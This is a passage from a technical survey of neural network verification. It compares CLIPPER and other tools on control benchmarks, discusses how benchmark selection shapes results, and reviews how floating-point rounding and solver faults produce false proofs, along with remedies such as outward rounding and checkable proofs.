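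By default, CLIPPER works one step at a time, like ReachLipBnB. At each step, it runs two searches per state variable to find the highest and lowest possible next values. An aircraft model with 12 state variables and 20 steps therefore needs 480 searches. The resulting ranges form a box at each step. These boxes can become too loose because a box doesn't capture relationships between variables, such as a high speed occurring only far from the target. If a check fails for this reason, CLIPPER can switch to linear bounds that express later states in terms of the initial state and the disturbances, which preserves some of these relationships.

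The equations of motion also need bounds, and here CLIPPER uses a grid inside a branch-and-bound search. It stores an upper and a lower value for the nonlinear function at each grid point, chosen so that the surfaces interpolated between them enclose the function everywhere. It then looks for a single linear function above the upper surface. That surface consists of flat pieces, so a linear function that is nowhere below it at the grid points is nowhere below it in between. For a given slope a, the lowest valid offset is therefore the largest value of

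U(p) − a·p

over all grid points p, where U(p) is the stored upper value. Here a finite list of points does prove something about all the points between them, because the stored values already allow for how the function can vary. When the search splits a cell, the program repeats the calculation with fewer grid points and usually gets a tighter bound.

CLIPPER can split the state at any time step or fix a ReLU in the controller. It chooses the split to which the current bound is most sensitive, as measured by the gradient. Akinwande and colleagues found that allowing splits at later steps as well as the first made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume for the same number of parts, but increased the running time by 15 to 25 per cent.

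CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for systems with neural network controllers. The table gives times in seconds for CLIPPER and three of the five programs it was compared with. An asterisk marks problems whose specification does not hold, where the time given is for computing the enclosures.

| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
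| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| TORA 1 (cart with a rotating arm) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | unsupported |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | unsupported |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | failed | 3,941 |
| Pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | failed | 61.1 | unsupported |
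| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | failed | 20.0 | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | failed | failed | failed | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | failed | failed | failed | unsupported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | failed | unsupported |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 | 7.4 | failed | unsupported |

Akinwande and colleagues count 10 of the 12 problems as solved. In four of these, the specification does not hold, so CLIPPER proved 6 of the 8 specifications that might be true. None of the six systems has more than six state variables. The 12-variable airplane model took only 14.6 seconds, but that run produced enclosures, not a safety proof. Every program that could handle the other 12-variable system failed on it. They also failed on spacecraft docking, which has four variables.

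OvertPoly encodes both the network and the equations of motion as a mixed-integer linear program. CLIPPER was between 5 and about 800 times faster than OvertPoly on the four problems OvertPoly supports. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation problems. CORA describes the reachable states with zonotopes, which are shapes with parallel opposite faces that can rotate with the system. A box around a set of states has to grow to contain the corners when the set turns, and CLIPPER needs many splits to make up for this.

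The proofs also apply to a simplified model in which the state changes in discrete steps. They do not rule out unsafe behaviour between steps or errors from replacing continuous motion with steps.

### Verification and optimisation with α,β-CROWN

The tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to give control problems to a general verifier. The user writes the controller, the equations of motion and the condition as a single computation, and the verifier bounds its output, tests it against a threshold or minimises it. A graphics processor can process tens of thousands of cells at once.

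One of the examples is a Lyapunov condition on a system with two state variables, each between −2 and 2. V must fall at every step, so the worst-case output is the largest value of

V(next state) − V(current state).

At the target, the state does not change and this difference is exactly zero, so no program can prove that it is negative everywhere. The example therefore requires a proof that the difference stays below a small positive number. This relaxed condition allows V to rise very slightly, so proving it does not by itself show that the system settles exactly at the target. Such problems can still take a very long time when there are more state variables. The search by Wei and colleagues took 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight state variables.

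The minimisation mode can plan a sequence of actions. Suppose a controller chooses one command between −5 and 5 at each of H steps to minimise an objective summed over the steps. The possible plans form an H-dimensional box, and the objective is a function on that box, even if a neural network predicts how the system responds. α,β-CROWN returns the best plan it has found and a certified lower bound on the objective for any plan.

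Longer plans make this much harder, because every extra step adds at least one input. A system with two commands per step and a 20-step horizon has 40 inputs.

### What a solved query leaves open

Almost all these benchmarks test only whether an output can cross a threshold, which may be far from the true maximum. Users therefore can't infer from the two-second proofs on ACAS Xu how long it would take to find the largest output to within a tolerance.

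How researchers choose the thresholds also affects the results. For the lattice networks, they draw each threshold at random, using sampled outputs to make it about equally likely to fall inside or outside the network's range. For the power-flow networks, they adjust the thresholds and input ranges until a simple gradient search no longer finds a violation. α,β-CROWN still found violations in 6 of the 69 resulting queries, while SuperSimple's gradient search found none.

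Time limits favour queries that a tool can finish in minutes, but some proposers deliberately remove the easy ones. The CIFAR-100 set excludes images that a single pass of linear bounds can certify. For another set, the proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 5 per cent timed out. He then picked 60 queries across a range of running times, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63 per cent of them. The same verifier thus has a success rate of 95 or 63 per cent on the same networks, depending on which queries are selected.

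Totals over all sets are also hard to interpret. The sentence classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters but account for almost a third of the queries in the main track. Developers can also tune their tools for each set, and many sets return year after year.

The competition's check on proofs was weak for the vision transformers. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The proposers had already removed the images for which a strong gradient attack could find a violation, so other tools had little chance of exposing a false proof. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong, and the competition's scoring cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

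## Audits of rounding errors and solver faults

The proofs about grids and branch-and-bound treat inputs, weights and bounds as real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in single precision, 53 in double precision), and they round the result of almost every operation. A program based on a correct theorem can therefore return a false bound.

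The exact output of the example network at x = 0.65 is 0.725. A double-precision program that evaluates the formula from left to right returns about 0.7250000000000003, because neither 0.60 nor 0.65 has an exact binary form. The excess is harmless, but it makes the claim "the output never exceeds 0.725" false for this program.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Single precision has no number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Hence

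(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

The order in which a computer adds floating-point numbers can change the rounded result. A neuron may add up hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. On some systems the order changes from run to run. A deployed network can therefore give different outputs from the one a verifier analysed, even though the weights are the same.

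In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce.

Rounding can also invalidate individual steps of a proof. For a function that never decreases, interval methods use its value at the upper end of the input interval as its maximum. SoftSign, a faster substitute for the sigmoid function, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does.

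### False proofs caused by rounding

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for false proofs by MIPVerify, which relies on the solver Gurobi. They trained one small image classifier on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and ran each with five standard implementations of its convolution layers, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. For each dataset, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified and altered them until it could only just certify them. Then they searched the certified region for an image that the network classified differently when run.

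Jia and Rinard found a counterexample for 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. One implementation, which uses a faster but less accurate way of computing convolutions, accounted for 32 of the 82. Because they chose borderline cases, these figures do not give an error rate for ordinary images.

CROWN, an earlier linear-relaxation method on which α,β-CROWN builds, was partly protected from false proofs by accident, because its bounds were too loose to prove a borderline case. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the altered ones. However, Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN's proof was false.

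Certificates based on a Lipschitz constant are also loose, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether they are loose enough to absorb rounding errors. The certifier he tested computes in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, he found false certificates only for regions with a radius of about two millionths or less. He also searched the certified test images at the radii researchers normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, and found no false certificates.

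He then changed the networks' weights to magnify rounding errors while hardly affecting the exact outputs. The accuracy of each network fell by less than two percentage points, and the certifier issued almost the same certificates as before. This time the search refuted 24 certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 370 on CIFAR-10, or between 0.25 and 7.9 per cent of those issued. The seriousness of rounding errors thus depends on the network, and a certifier that uses only exact real arithmetic cannot detect which networks are affected.

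Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on how the computer does the arithmetic. One version classifies 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. The output of others depends on the order of additions. A practically sound verifier should refuse to certify any image for these networks, because some ways of running them give wrong answers.

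Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including MIPVerify and β-CROWN, on 100 images. All ten configurations passed the easiest test of addition order, but all failed the hardest one and the test of precision. The network in the hardest test showed no faulty behavior in the eight environments the researchers tried, so that failure concerns an order of additions that is possible but that they did not observe. The results give little evidence of how often such problems occur in networks built without intent to deceive, and they matter most to users who verify a network supplied by someone else.

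### An undecided result that counted as a proof

A program can report a false bound without any rounding error if it mishandles its solver's result. Sherlock, a tool by Dutta and colleagues that implements their algorithm, uses a solver to check whether any input produces an output that exceeds the latest local maximum by at least the tolerance. The solver may find such an input, prove that none exists, or stop without an answer. In 2019, Stuart and Duggirala reported in *Comparison of Two Approaches for Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that Sherlock appeared to treat stopping without an answer as proof that no such input existed.

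In the earlier run on the example network, the solver's first threshold was 0.51. If the solver had stopped at that threshold without an answer, a program with this fault would have reported 0.51 as a proven upper limit, although the true maximum is 0.725.

Stuart and Duggirala ran the tool on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, using four images and four perturbation sizes. Gurobi's result was inconclusive in 2 of the 16 cases. In both, a zonotope-based verifier also proved the classification safe, so the tool's result was correct. Stuart and Duggirala therefore describe the problem as potential unsoundness in the implementation and accept the underlying theory. But the zonotope-based verifier confirmed only the classification, so the reported maxima may still have been too low.

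A program can avoid this fault by reporting "undecided" or by returning the upper bound the solver had reached when it stopped. The bisection procedure of Giraud and colleagues errs in the safer direction, because a timeout never lowers its upper limit.

Such faults are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query on a set of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case in *SoundnessBench* and offer a direct test. They trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while resisting the usual attacks on nearby inputs. Any verifier that certifies a region containing one of the chosen inputs must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and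 NeuralSAT. Passing it would not prove a verifier sound, because the chosen inputs can reveal only some kinds of error.

### Outward rounding and interval solvers

Outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, can protect a verifier's own calculations from rounding errors. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 becomes the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the exact answer, 1. Preciado's grid checks also used outward rounding.

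But the interval may not contain the output of every deployed program. If the verifier subtracts first and then adds 1, nothing needs rounding and the interval is [1, 1]. A deployed program that adds 1 first returns 0, which is outside that interval. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen with any fixed rounding mode when the order is unknown. They suspect that finding an order whose interval covers the results of all other orders is NP-hard, and show that sorting the terms by size does not solve the problem. Outward rounding does cover the deployed output if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed program.

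Interval constraint solvers combine outward rounding with a search over the inputs. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), present one called JET, which needs no integer variables for the ReLUs. JET keeps an interval for every number in the network and adds the constraint that the output violates the property. It then uses the network's equations to narrow the intervals, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from that constraint. An empty interval proves that the cell contains no violation. Otherwise, JET tests the cell's midpoint and, if that does not violate the property, splits the cell in half along its widest input.

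Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four verifiers on nine queries about networks with one hidden layer. They switched off the attacks that these tools normally run first and allowed five minutes per query.

| Program | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET, processor or graphics processor | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT, processor, outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
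| α,β-CROWN, processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Marabou, processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT, processor or graphics processor | 8 | 0 | 1 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs. Tsao and Talbot attribute them to rounding, but the experiment does not rule out other bugs. With their competition settings, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had given no wrong answers on this set. Nine queries are too few to rank the tools, but they show how much outward rounding can slow a tool down. PyRAT has to switch the processor's rounding mode repeatedly, and the library it uses on graphics processors does not let it control the rounding mode.

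Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding but takes much longer. Murray reports that computing the norms of a CIFAR-10 network's weight matrices exactly took tens of hours. His method computes in double precision, tracks the rounding error and adds it to the result. It took 19.5 seconds and gave practically the same norms.

Another option is to change the network. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, large enough for the program to round away any numerical error. All implementations then give identical outputs, and a verifier can analyze them exactly. However, the user has to train and verify a different kind of network, which researchers have studied much less.

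### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also record its justification for discarding each part of the search, so that a simpler program can check it. On the example's rising piece, the β-CROWN calculation reached the exact bound of 0.725 with β = 8.5. Given this value of β, a checker can confirm the bound with one line of arithmetic, regardless of how the verifier found β.

Marabou can produce such proofs for whole search trees. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that if numerical error has led to a false claim, the check fails at one of the discarded parts and the user gets a warning. Requiring a proof would also expose the fault that Stuart and Duggirala described, because a solver that stops without reaching a result has no proof to supply.

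The user then has to trust only the checker, which is small enough to verify, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. But Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that itself computed in floating point. So Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and used Imandra to prove the mathematics behind the checker. An earlier report on that work, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), offers several checking modes because more reliable checking is usually slower.

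Proofs can also become very long. No known method keeps them to polynomial length for every true property, and finding one would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. Even a carefully checked proof about the network in exact arithmetic does not cover a deployed program that rounds its calculations.

Counterexamples are much easier to check than proofs, but when the violation is tiny, the result can still depend on the tolerances and software used. Earlier verification competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, so they could count both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's "refutation" of it as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy the original limits exactly and ran the network in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but the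 organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. They called this a compromise, because another environment might still classify a borderline case differently.

### Which results each method puts at risk

A grid value computed on the deployed system is an output the system produced, so rounding cannot invalidate it as a lower bound on that system's worst case. The system may not reproduce the value exactly if its order of additions varies. The same is true of an incumbent in branch-and-bound, provided the program evaluates it on the deployed system and not on a copy inside the verifier.

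The grid's upper limit has no such protection. It depends on a Lipschitz constant, and the deployed network has none, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's solution is to keep L for the exact network and bound the rounding error separately. He proves the result for a ball around one input, and the same steps work for a grid. If E is a proven limit on the difference between the deployed and exact outputs anywhere in the box, then

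deployed output ≤ best deployed grid value + Lτ + 2E.

One E accounts for the difference between the deployed and exact values at the grid point, and the other accounts for the difference between them at the unevaluated input. A finer grid reduces Lτ but not 2E, so this argument cannot certify a tolerance below 2E.

In Murray's experiments, allowing for rounding error lowered the share of certified images from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent on MNIST and from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the allowance was on average slightly larger than the Lipschitz margin. Comparing the network with a double-precision run before deployment gave tighter limits on the rounding error and raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0 per cent.

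The computed value of L can also be wrong. Power iteration, a common way to compute the norm of a weight matrix, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small. This error affects every cell of the grid.

Branch-and-bound with the centre bound needs the same L and the same allowance of 2E. Bounds from the weights do not need L, but they involve many more calculations, and a bound that is too low can make the program discard the cell with the maximum. These small errors do not add up across cells, so if every cell's bound is too low by at most e, the final upper limit is too low by at most e. Counting an undecided result as a proof is more dangerous, because the discarded cell may contain an output of any size.
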